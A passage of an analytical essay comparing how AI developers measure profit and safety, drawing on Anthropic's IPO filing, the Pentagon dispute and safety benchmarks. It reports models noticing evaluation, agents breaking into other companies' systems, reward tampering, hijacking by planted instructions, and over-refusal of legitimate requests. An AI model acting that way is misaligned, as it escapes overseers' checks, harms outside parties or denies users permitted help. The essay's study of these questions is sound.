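# Measuring safety against profit: how AI developers set and balance their objectives

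## Why profit is easier to measure than safety

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time, have much better measures of profit than of safety. A measure is a number or grade that stands in for something nobody can observe directly. The best-known frontier developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies want to make money from their models, and they also promise the public that the models will be safe. Anyone who sets their objectives or judges them from outside needs to be able to tell how well they are doing at both.

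Some developers have built their promise into their legal structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Many developers have also published a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out the safeguards they must have in place before continuing work on a model with certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy.

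The Associated Press wrote in November 2026 that whatever public benefit a company picks will probably be much harder to measure than profits. In the same story, which Boston 25 News ran as *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, experts said that Anthropic's arrangements give it wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Public benefit is broader than safety, since it includes curing diseases as well as avoiding disasters, but the AP's observation about measurement applies to safety too.

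In its strongest form, the claim is that two competent accountants using the same records and rulebook will arrive at nearly the same profit for a developer, while competent safety researchers may still disagree about whether the company became safer over the year, even if they have every log and test result it holds. More records would narrow the disagreement but not end it, because safety is hard to define, observe and combine into an overall measure.

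### Meaning, observation and aggregation

Some people use "safety" to mean that a model refuses to help build a weapon, others that a model stays within the limits its operators set, and others that society gets through the arrival of powerful AI unharmed. Company charters do little to settle the definition. Willison (2026) compared successive versions of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation. The 2021 version committed the company to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while the later versions, up to 2024, have "the long term benefit of humanity". A lawyer could argue that the new wording is wider or that it is narrower, but nobody could compute how much the goal changed. When a company changes an accounting policy, by contrast, it normally restates earlier figures so that readers can see the effect in dollars.

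Even if everyone agreed on a definition of safety, it would still be hard to observe, because most of the harm in question is rare, delayed or borne by outsiders. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, and it does not appear in the company's profit. Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public, has many examples. *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril*, in The Straits Times, describes a draft in which the company warned that misaligned systems, which pursue ends their makers did not intend, could corrupt institutional decision-making and cause large-scale harm. Such harm would be largely an externality, because most of the people exposed to it would never have bought anything from Anthropic.

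Anthropic estimated in its filing that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026), a research firm's profile of the company. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion of its $33.2 billion in revenue. The accounts include all of this money but have no line for whatever harm came with it. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), the violators probably include rival laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers, so some of that harm may be purely commercial.

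Insurance is the usual way to put a price on a rare harm. An insurer pools many similar risks, estimates how often the harm will occur and charges a premium, which the insured company must record as a cost. This may not work for the worst AI harms. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

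In the September draft of the prospectus, Anthropic conceded that models may notice when they are being evaluated, which "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Test results also go out of date quickly. The company warned that using AI to speed up its own research could advance capabilities faster than it can validate the matching safety measures, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

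Aggregation is the problem of combining separate facts about safety into one measure. Suppose a developer halves the rate at which its model gives useful help to cybercriminals, but in the same year its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) twice break into other companies' systems. Whether the developer became safer depends on how much weight each fact gets, and the facts alone don't determine that. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to look in the prospectus for material safety incidents, governance, testing and monitoring. This is sensible advice, but it gives investors a list of separate findings without an overall measure of safety.

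Profit also combines very different things, which is possible because each has a dollar amount. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash* (2026) noted that Anthropic's operating loss for 2025 included $1.5 billion for the Bartz settlement, which ended a copyright suit by authors. The lawsuit turned a harm alleged by people outside the company into a sum of money, which the company could then record in its accounts alongside salaries and chips. Most of the harms that worry safety researchers have not been converted into money this way, and some never could be.

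### What makes profit usable

A single currency does the first part of the work, since it lets a company subtract what it paid for electricity from what it earned on subscriptions. Shared rules do the next. US companies follow generally accepted accounting principles, which settle such questions as when a sale counts as revenue and over how many years to spread the cost of a machine. An outside auditor then tests the annual accounts against the underlying records. (Half-year figures in a prospectus normally get a lighter review, though the same rules govern them and a later annual audit covers the period.)

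Common rules also make different companies comparable. Fortune (2026) noted that the average company in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology-heavy firms, traded at about 34 times its past year's earnings and 25 times its expected earnings. At those ratios, Anthropic would need annual profits of roughly $59 billion to $79 billion to justify a $2 trillion valuation. People can dispute whether the comparison is apt, but anyone can check the arithmetic. The economist Michael Jensen's case for giving a company a single objective, which a later section examines, relies on money allowing such comparisons.

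Feedback on profit is also fast. Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the reversal largely to $5 billion of computing capacity on expensive short-term contracts, according to Boran in *Anthropic's guide on how to lose $104bn by being worth too much*. Within about a month of the quarter's end, management and investors knew the size of the setback and had a proposed cause, and the next quarter's results would test that explanation.

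Once shares trade, their market price also gives an estimate of all future profit, made by people who lose money if they are wrong. The estimate is noisy. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), prospective buyers put Anthropic's fair value at up to $2 trillion in early October 2026, and by November some were considering $1.1 trillion. This uncertainty somewhat weakens the contrast between profit and safety. Past profit is easy to measure, but shareholders care about the company's long-run value, which lies in the future, as most AI harm does. Still, each quarter's results slightly correct estimates of that value, while estimates of the chance of a catastrophe get no such regular correction, and a catastrophe itself would correct them too late to be useful.

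Profit is still subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people gain by improving it. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit can postpone maintenance, or publish an "adjusted" figure that leaves out awkward costs. But rules limit the manager's discretion, auditors look for breaches, and short sellers make money by finding what the auditors missed. Measures of safety are subject to the same pressure but have much less protection.

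### Anthropic's accounts as a test

Anthropic's stock market listing is a hard test of the claim, because the company's profit figures looked contradictory at first. Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus on 1 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), published it on 26 October and added third-quarter figures on 2 November. On 18 November it priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a public offering of $81.3 billion, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. Seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock privately, bringing the total to $107.3 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion including stock options and similar claims, and about $1.1 trillion without them, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5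 trillion valuation* (2026). News outlets called it the largest listing on record. That is true of the sums at pricing, since SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, but SpaceX later reached $85.7 billion by selling extra shares under an option, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026).

For the first half of 2026 a reader could find at least four answers to the question of whether Anthropic made money.

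| Figure, January–June 2026 | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Net loss | −$80.7 billion | Everything, including changes in the value of securities the company has issued |
| Operating loss | −$0.7 billion | Revenue less the cost of running the business |
| Adjusted operating income | +$1.6 billion | The operating result before stock-based pay and non-cash charitable gifts |
| Cash flow | +$3.9 billion | Cash the business took in, less cash it paid out |

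One company both lost $80.7 billion and made $1.6 billion in the same six months, so a sceptic could fairly question whether profit is easy to measure.

A reader can reconcile the profit and loss figures step by step. Adjusted operating income was $1,618 million. Adjusted results leave out stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions, as Sacra explained, and subtracting these costs of about $2.3 billion gives the operating loss of $693 million. A charge of $72,388 million for changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments makes up most of the gap between the operating loss and the net loss. The remaining $7.7 billion or so comes from other lines that Financial Express did not itemise.

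The charge for the half-year was so large because Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May, which increased the value of its convertible notes. A convertible note is a loan that the investor will later exchange for shares, so until the exchange, the value of the debt depends on the company's valuation. In a simplified case, if a note will convert into 1% of a company and the company's valuation rises from $100 billion to $400 billion, the note's value rises from $1 billion to $4 billion. The company has paid out nothing more, but its debt to the investor has grown by $3 billion. US accounting rules require Anthropic to record this kind of growth as a loss.

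Several outside checks support this reading. The same charge was $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). With the $72.4 billion for early 2026, the total is $113.1 billion, within rounding of the $113.2 billion that the blogger thezvi took from the filing's running total. The cash figures are also consistent with it. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had used only about $9.4 billion since its founding. The same movement appears in investors' books. Amazon reported a $12.3 billion increase in a single quarter, mainly from its preferred stock in Anthropic, and *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, described the investor's gain as the issuer's charge.

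People still disagree about which figures to use for which purpose. Boran called the net loss almost useless as a guide to how the business is doing, and thezvi thought the $72 billion was a real expense in some senses and not in others, but neither disputes the amount.

Company accounts do involve some judgement. Anthropic runs its computing capacity as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides the cost between research and serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The outlet's estimate that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar after serving costs depends on that division, and a different split could make the product look much less profitable. But it could not change the total computing bill of $8.95 billion, so any cost removed from one line would have to appear in another.

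### Why safety has no such reconciliation

Some facts about Anthropic's safety are also public. Anthropic says about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026. Its prospectus lists 88 risk factors over 93 pages. Labs disclosed over the summer that Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, had broken into other companies' systems. None of these facts can be calculated from another by adding and subtracting.

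The four profit figures fit together because each is a selection from the same records, under a stated rule about what to leave out, whereas the safety figures have no common records behind them. Working out the number of break-ins from the 6% would require knowing how much an extra unit of safety research lowers the rate of break-ins, which is an open scientific question. Even a rise from 6% to 12% would not show whether safety had improved, because the company might have become more careful, or its models might have become more dangerous and needed more work to contain.

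Gaps in safety records are also harder to find than gaps in financial ones. Every payment involves another party, and a supplier who goes unpaid will complain. When a failure in a model goes unnoticed, the people it might eventually hurt have nothing to complain about yet. This makes it hard to hold a company to its promises about safety. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the opening of trading on 19 November that the company would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He may well mean it, but he did not state how much confidence is enough or who would measure it.

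Accounting was once a mess too, and people took centuries to build its conventions. Safety could also acquire conventions, such as standard definitions of an incident, common tests, and inspectors with access to the records. These would do a great deal to clarify what safety measurements mean and to help people observe harms that happen often enough to count. They would help less with a catastrophe that has not yet happened, and they would not settle how to weigh different harms against each other. To create a single unit of safety, somebody would have to decide how many cases of fraud equal a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic, on behalf of everyone exposed to either. Prices contain value judgements as well, but for most entries in a company's accounts, a buyer and a seller made the judgement for themselves and agreed on it.

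## Stating what "safety" covers

Before weighing one harm against another, people have to decide which harms count. People who talk about AI safety disagree about this, often without noticing, because each group uses "safety" to mean preventing the harm it deals with at work.

### Six meanings in use

Plaintiffs and consumer regulators mostly use "safety" to mean that a product does not hurt the person using it. In several lawsuits against OpenAI, plaintiffs allege psychological manipulation, wrongful death and assisted suicide, according to Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, seems to have had this meaning in mind when he announced OpenAI's new corporate structure and said the top priority was "protecting our kids".

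AI ethics researchers focus more on unfairness, privacy violations and other harms to society. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, lists bias, deepfakes, intellectual property, privacy and energy use among their concerns.

Developers often mean the prevention of deliberate misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model after finding that it could exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards against dangerous cyber, biological and chemical requests, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*

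Security specialists want to protect the model itself from people who would steal it, tamper with its training data or trick it. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) separates this from safety, which it defines as avoiding unintended harm when nobody is attacking the system. By that definition, stopping a terrorist from getting help from a chatbot isn't a safety measure, though most developers would call it one.

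Another group uses "safety" to mean human control over very capable systems. Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly in this camp, says AI safety is mainly about what happens once AI can rival humanity for control of the world. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the idea to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about AI as a threat to human survival.

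Finally, some people use "safety" to mean restraint in military use. This differs from the other meanings because the model may work as designed and do exactly what the customer wants, while harming the people it is used against.

Specialists at a US National Science Foundation workshop had no single concise definition of safety, according to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). Some defined it by the system's state (for example, a drone never hits the ceiling), others by the system's resistance to adversaries or its effect on people. The report adds that people can still perceive a system as unsafe when it meets the technical definitions.

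### Attempts at a single definition

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose defining AI safety research broadly, as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Bias and privacy therefore count alongside bioterrorism and loss of control. The definition excludes some research, such as work on who may legitimately hold power over AI or how AI could help people flourish.

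The two philosophers compare their definition with two narrower ones. One limits the field to catastrophic risks from future systems, and the other to work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are. They ask whether each definition explains why the field's central projects belong together, and whether adopting it would reduce harm.

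They think the catastrophic definition fails to explain the field because most technical work is on present models and has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because of what was in its training data. The engineering definition leaves out theoretical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power. They also argue that any narrower definition would hinder efforts to reduce harm by giving useful projects lower priority for reasons unrelated to their merit. Such a definition may also let developers talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

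One objection to the broad definition is that work on catastrophes would lose priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it reduced harm the most, though they doubt it would. But this requires comparing the merits of very different projects. A funder can measure a fall in biased answers much more easily than a fall in the chance of extinction, so in practice the broad definition may favour work on harms that are easy to measure. The definition also defines a field of research, whereas a developer needs to know when a particular model is safe enough to sell.

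In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed what safety researchers publish. They searched two databases, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and cut the resulting 2,783 papers to 383 by reading them. They sorted these into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that leads a model to make mistakes. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as a system tampering with its own reward, and included the few papers on existential risk. *AI Safety for Everyone* concludes that the field needs a pluralistic conception of safety.

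Their method probably favoured this result. They searched for variants of "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", which would bring in many papers about noisy data, though they then dropped papers without a clear safety motive. They acknowledge that the search ended in November 2023 and left out online forums, where people worried about loss of control do much of their writing. The number of papers on a danger also doesn't measure how much attention it deserves.

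In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) answers the objection that fixes for today's systems won't scale to superintelligence by arguing that safety engineering has always been incremental. Her example is aircraft inspection, which grew into today's strict airworthiness rules over decades of learning from failures. The analogy works well for harms that society can survive and study, but less well for a loss of control that leaves nobody able to correct the mistake.

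She also argues that talk of extinction, which some people defend as useful for attracting money and attention, becomes counterproductive when it crowds out other research. Häggström doubts that this happens. He cites a 2023 study by Grunewald, in which AI ethics appeared to gain attention and resources after a surge of publicity about existential risk, and an experiment by Friedrich, in which people who had read about AI safety became more supportive of work on AI ethics. He admits that neither is conclusive.

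Safety engineers raise a different objection. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that AI developers confuse safety with a system doing what its makers intended. A system can meet every requirement and still hurt people if the requirements themselves were dangerous. On this view, alignment with the makers' intentions is not part of safety at all. The objection matters most for military use, where the makers may intend the system to harm someone.

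### When one kind of safety reduces another

Under the broad definition, some meanings of "safety" conflict. For instance, refusing more requests reduces misuse but denies help to legitimate users. Suppose 10,000 people ask a model about software flaws and 100 of them are attackers. A filter that blocks 90% of the attackers and wrongly blocks 5% of everyone else will block 90 attackers and 495 legitimate users. The filter is worth using only if blocking an attacker prevents at least 5.5 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate user causes.

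The best argument for refusing is that one attack can hurt thousands of people, while most refused users lose only a little time. The best argument for answering is that attackers can often get the same help elsewhere, while a defender who is refused leaves a flaw open to every attacker. Mythos can be used for both attack and defense. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described it to CNBC as a model for both finding and patching vulnerabilities.

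Another conflict concerns publishing a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer. Publishing them lets outsiders test the model without permission and study its internal computations. Studying those computations could be important, since Harding and Kirk-Giannini report that many researchers think watching a model's behaviour won't give enough assurance as models become more agentic. Some people in the industry support combining openness with safety. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting on the two subjects, has co-authors from Mozilla, Hugging Face and Meta.

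The argument against publishing a model's weights is that the developer can then no longer monitor misuse, fix a flaw in every copy or stop people from training the safeguards away. A developer that waits can still publish later, while a release can't be undone. This hardly matters for a weak model, where the benefits of scrutiny probably outweigh the risks. The case for waiting is stronger when nobody yet knows what a model can do.

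Slowing down may reduce one developer's risk but hand the lead to a less careful one. Suppose that only the leading developer can cause a catastrophe. A careful leader has a 2% chance of causing one, and its rival would have a 6% chance if it led. By slowing down, the leader cuts its own chance to 1% but has a 25% chance of losing the lead. The overall chance of catastrophe then rises from 2% to 2.25%. In this example, slowing down makes the world safer only if the chance of losing the lead is below 20%.

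Dario Amodei argued in a September essay, quoted by NPR, that not building AI denies people its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", though he also called building it too fast reckless. The best reply is that every developer can believe its rivals are less careful, and if they all act on that belief, none slows down. Rivals may also show restraint if one developer does. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the race between developers "a bad thing" in November and said that more caution was warranted.

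### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a dispute over restrictions on military use of Claude. Anthropic accepted some military work. It had offered its models to defence agencies through the contractor Palantir since November 2024, and it signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

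Anthropic wanted assurances that the Department of War would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes. On 26 February, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to drop the two exceptions. According to Plushcap's summary of the statement, he cited democratic values and the unreliability of current AI. He also said that the department was making contradictory threats, to label Anthropic a security risk and to force it to supply Claude as essential to national security.

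On 3 March the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The designation let the Department of War bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged the two decisions in different courts, which reached opposite results.

| Who judged the restrictions | The standard | The judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Are these uses reliable and compatible with democratic values? | No, so the restrictions should stay |
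| Department of War | Can the military count on the model for any lawful task? | No, so the supplier is a risk |
| Federal court in California, August | Does the law on risks from an "adversary" apply, and did the department punish Anthropic for its speech? | The law did not apply, and the department did punish Anthropic |
| Appeals court in Washington, September | Could the Secretary reasonably see a risk that "any person" might manipulate the system? | Yes, by two votes to one |

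Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the two laws define a supply chain risk differently. The law before the California court concerns an "adversary" that may compromise a system. The law before the appeals court covers "any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system. The majority held that this second law does not require hostile intent, but the dissenting judge thought it did.

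The Pentagon's best argument is about the lives of its personnel. It told the appeals court that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). As evidence, it said that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms of use. There is also a democratic argument that an elected government, which answers to courts and voters, and not a private supplier, should decide how its forces use a lawful tool.

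Anthropic's best argument is that a lawful use can still be unsafe. A lawful weapon can kill the wrong people if it selects the wrong target, and a developer knows its model's weaknesses better than its customers do. A customer that rejects the developer's terms can buy from another supplier. The designation went further, because it also restricted what other companies could use in their work for the department.

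The evidence that Claude would fail soldiers is fairly weak. Anthropic later resolved the refusals the court cited, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. Freedom Bunker noted that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. But Anthropic's objection to a particular operation shows the department had some basis for fearing a veto.

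The two sides describe the restrictions differently. On 20 November Michael complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader set of restrictions than the two exceptions Anthropic says it insisted on.

The appeals court considered whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, not whose idea of safety was better. It read unclear parts of the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Anthropic petitioned the full court for a rehearing on 13 October, and Morse thinks the court will probably grant one (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The government opposed the petition on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

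### The wording of OpenAI's mission

Another way to avoid conflicts over safety is to leave the word out. US nonprofits describe their mission each year in a public tax form, and Ebrahim compared OpenAI's forms. In the form for 2022, OpenAI described its aim as to build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity", free of any pressure to earn a financial return. The word "safely" was still there as of 2023, but in the form for 2024, filed in late 2025, the mission became "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

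OpenAI dropped "safely" and the promise about financial return. It also replaced "build" with "ensure", so the mission no longer depends on OpenAI building the technology itself. Ebrahim reads the changes as a sign that the company now puts profit ahead of safety. However, OpenAI's website still mentions safety, and a safety committee may be able to halt a release under the company's October 2025 restructuring agreement. Ebrahim answers that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when the mission doesn't mention it.

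He is probably right that the deletion makes accountability harder, but OpenAI's forms did not say what "safely" meant, so a regulator would already have struggled to show that the company had broken its promise. The deletion is weak evidence of OpenAI's priorities. The company's spending and release decisions would be better evidence.

### Making a pledge checkable

A usable definition of safety has to answer five questions:

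- What kind of harm does it cover?
- Who might suffer the harm?
- How severe must the harm be?
- Over what period does the promise apply?
- What is the alternative for comparison?

On the first day of trading, Amodei pledged to wait until Anthropic is confident that its systems "are safe and will remain under human control". This does not fully answer any of the questions above. "Safe" could have any of the six meanings. "Human control" is narrower, but it is unclear whether Anthropic's agents were under control when they broke into other companies' systems, since people could presumably still have switched them off. Amodei did not say whether the promise protects outsiders as well as customers, how bad a harm would have to be to count, or whether the promise continues after release.

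He also didn't say what a release should be compared with, which may matter most. A model could look dangerous compared with no release but acceptable compared with a rival's model. If the alternative is authoritarian powers taking the lead, almost any release could look acceptable.

Here is one way to rewrite the pledge, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

> Anthropic will not give customers or the open internet access to a model more capable than those it already sells until an evaluator it does not own has tested the model in a sealed network. The evaluator will test for two harms to the public: helping a person without specialist training make a weapon that could kill 1,000 people, and entering computer systems without permission. Anthropic will publish the pass marks before testing begins. It will withhold access if the model misses a pass mark or does worse on either test than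 the most capable model Anthropic already sells. For two years after release, it will publish every confirmed case of either harm within 30 days of learning of it. These terms apply to all customers, including governments.

This version is much narrower than the original, and its value depends on how good the tests are. It also leaves out bias, privacy and autonomous weapons. A researcher in AI ethics would want to add to the list of harms, and a Pentagon official might want to delete its last sentence. But both could point to the words they would change, and an outsider could tell if Anthropic broke the promise.

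## Choosing measures of safety

The rewritten pledge relies on two tests and a count of harmful cases, but a developer can track safety in other ways. It can add up its safety spending, check whether staff followed agreed procedures, or write a full argument that a model is safe enough. Any of these measures can improve while people remain in just as much danger.

### Inputs and processes

Inputs are the staff, money and computing power that a developer devotes to safety. The company already records them, in familiar units. OpenAI made the best-known pledge of this kind in July 2023, when it set up a team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years.

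This was more precise than most promises about safety, but it covered only the computing power OpenAI had up to then. If a company has 100 units of computing power when it makes such a pledge and 1,000 units three years later, the 20 units it promised are only 2% of its later capacity. OpenAI also didn't regularly publish how much computing power the team received. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that its share had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

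If that report is right, the pledge did reveal something about OpenAI's priorities, because computing power is scarce and the company preferred to use it elsewhere. But providing the full 20% would not have shown that OpenAI's models were safer, since the research might have failed. A very low input is therefore better evidence of danger than a high input is of safety.

Developers can also raise an input measure by relabelling work as safety research. Ren, Basart and colleagues observed in *Safetywashing* (2024) that research from a safety team often counts as safety research by default, even when it would look like ordinary capabilities work under other names. Anthropic's figure of about 6% of research computing power depends on where the company draws the line between safety and capabilities. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it easier both to control and to sell.

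Process measures record whether a developer took the steps it said it would take. Most of these steps come from frontier safety frameworks, and 12 companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, found that developers typically plan to evaluate models during training, before deployment and after it. An auditor can check whether they did so by comparing the test dates with the release date.

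The auditor would learn less about whether the tests were any good. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model, trained to work on its own for long periods, that failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had missed these failures, and the company paused access to the model. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI had run its tests would presumably have found nothing wrong.

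A developer can game a process measure by putting as little effort as possible into each step, or by limiting which models the process covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU rules, applies to covered models the company has deployed externally, but to internal use only in some cases. That limit could matter because the July failures happened inside the company.

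### Benchmark scores

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks on which researchers score a model's behaviour. Unlike spending or procedures, it measures something the model does. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, and they let people compare models from different developers.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 AI safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81%) test only for known risks with triggers chosen in advance, such as a standard list of harmful requests. Another 33 search for new forms of a known risk, and only two look for dangers nobody had foreseen. About 79% reduce safety to pass or fail, so a rude joke and working instructions for a poison can each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks grade how severe a harm is, and 14 of those justify the grades. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and say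 the counts show trends rather than exact quantities.

The review also points out that a refusal rate takes no account of how often people make the request. Its proposed correction is:

> calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × how often such requests occur

Yu and colleagues applied this to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. They took its refusal rates from one benchmark and the frequency of each type of request from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. The model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm, and these made up 0.05% of real use. Multiplying the 2.2% it answered by 0.05% gives 0.000011, or about one answered self-harm request in every 100,000 requests of all kinds.

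| Type of request | Requests per 100,000 | Refusal rate | Answered per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 50 | 97.8% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 140 | 95.1% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 790 | 84.8% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 5,930 | 80.6% | 1,150 |

(The paper's main table swaps the refusal rates for violence and sexual content. The last two rows use the rates in its appendix.)

The refusal rates differ by less than 20 percentage points, while the numbers of answered requests differ by a factor of about 1,000. The correction is an improvement, but it combines two different sets of requests. The benchmark contains prompts that a model should refuse, while "sexual content" in real use may include a lot of harmless fiction. The formula also leaves out severity, even though one answered request from a terrorist could do more harm than a thousand explicit stories.

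Yu and colleagues extend the formula by multiplying it by the cost of each harm. They estimate that a small platform, with 1,000 daily users making ten requests each, might face copyright liability of around $10,000 a year from a model that fails only 0.6% of the relevant tests. They assume that about one infringement in 500 leads to a lawsuit, so the estimate covers what the platform would pay but leaves out the losses of copyright holders who don't sue.

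Another of their examples shows how much the number of users can matter. They tested how well chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental-health crises. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good response in 12.5% of cases. But they estimated that OpenAI's model could cause about 14 times as much harm, mostly because they assumed that ChatGPT had 59% of the users and Claude 3%. Someone choosing a chatbot for a teenager would care about the failure rate, while a public health official would care about the estimated harm.

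Scoring rules can also reward useless behaviour. A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on any benchmark that counts only harmful answers. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar flaw in R-Judge, which shows a model records of what AI agents did and asks whether each record is unsafe. Its main score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records it catches):

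> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

Another benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the safest score of 18 models. But on other benchmarks it resisted only about a third of attempts to hijack it with planted instructions, and it labelled 4% of harmless records as harmless. It may have done well on AgentHarm partly because it was too weak to finish the tasks.

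### Safety scores that follow capability

In 2024 Ren and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from a model's general ability. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning.
2. They used principal component analysis, a method that finds the single weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they called it the capabilities score.
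3. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they have no consistent relation, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

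| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Whether people or AI judges like the answers (MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena) | 78.7%, 62.1% |
| Knowledge of ordinary morality (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Hard questions for research on supervising stronger models (GPQA, QuALITY) | 77.7%, 88.8% |
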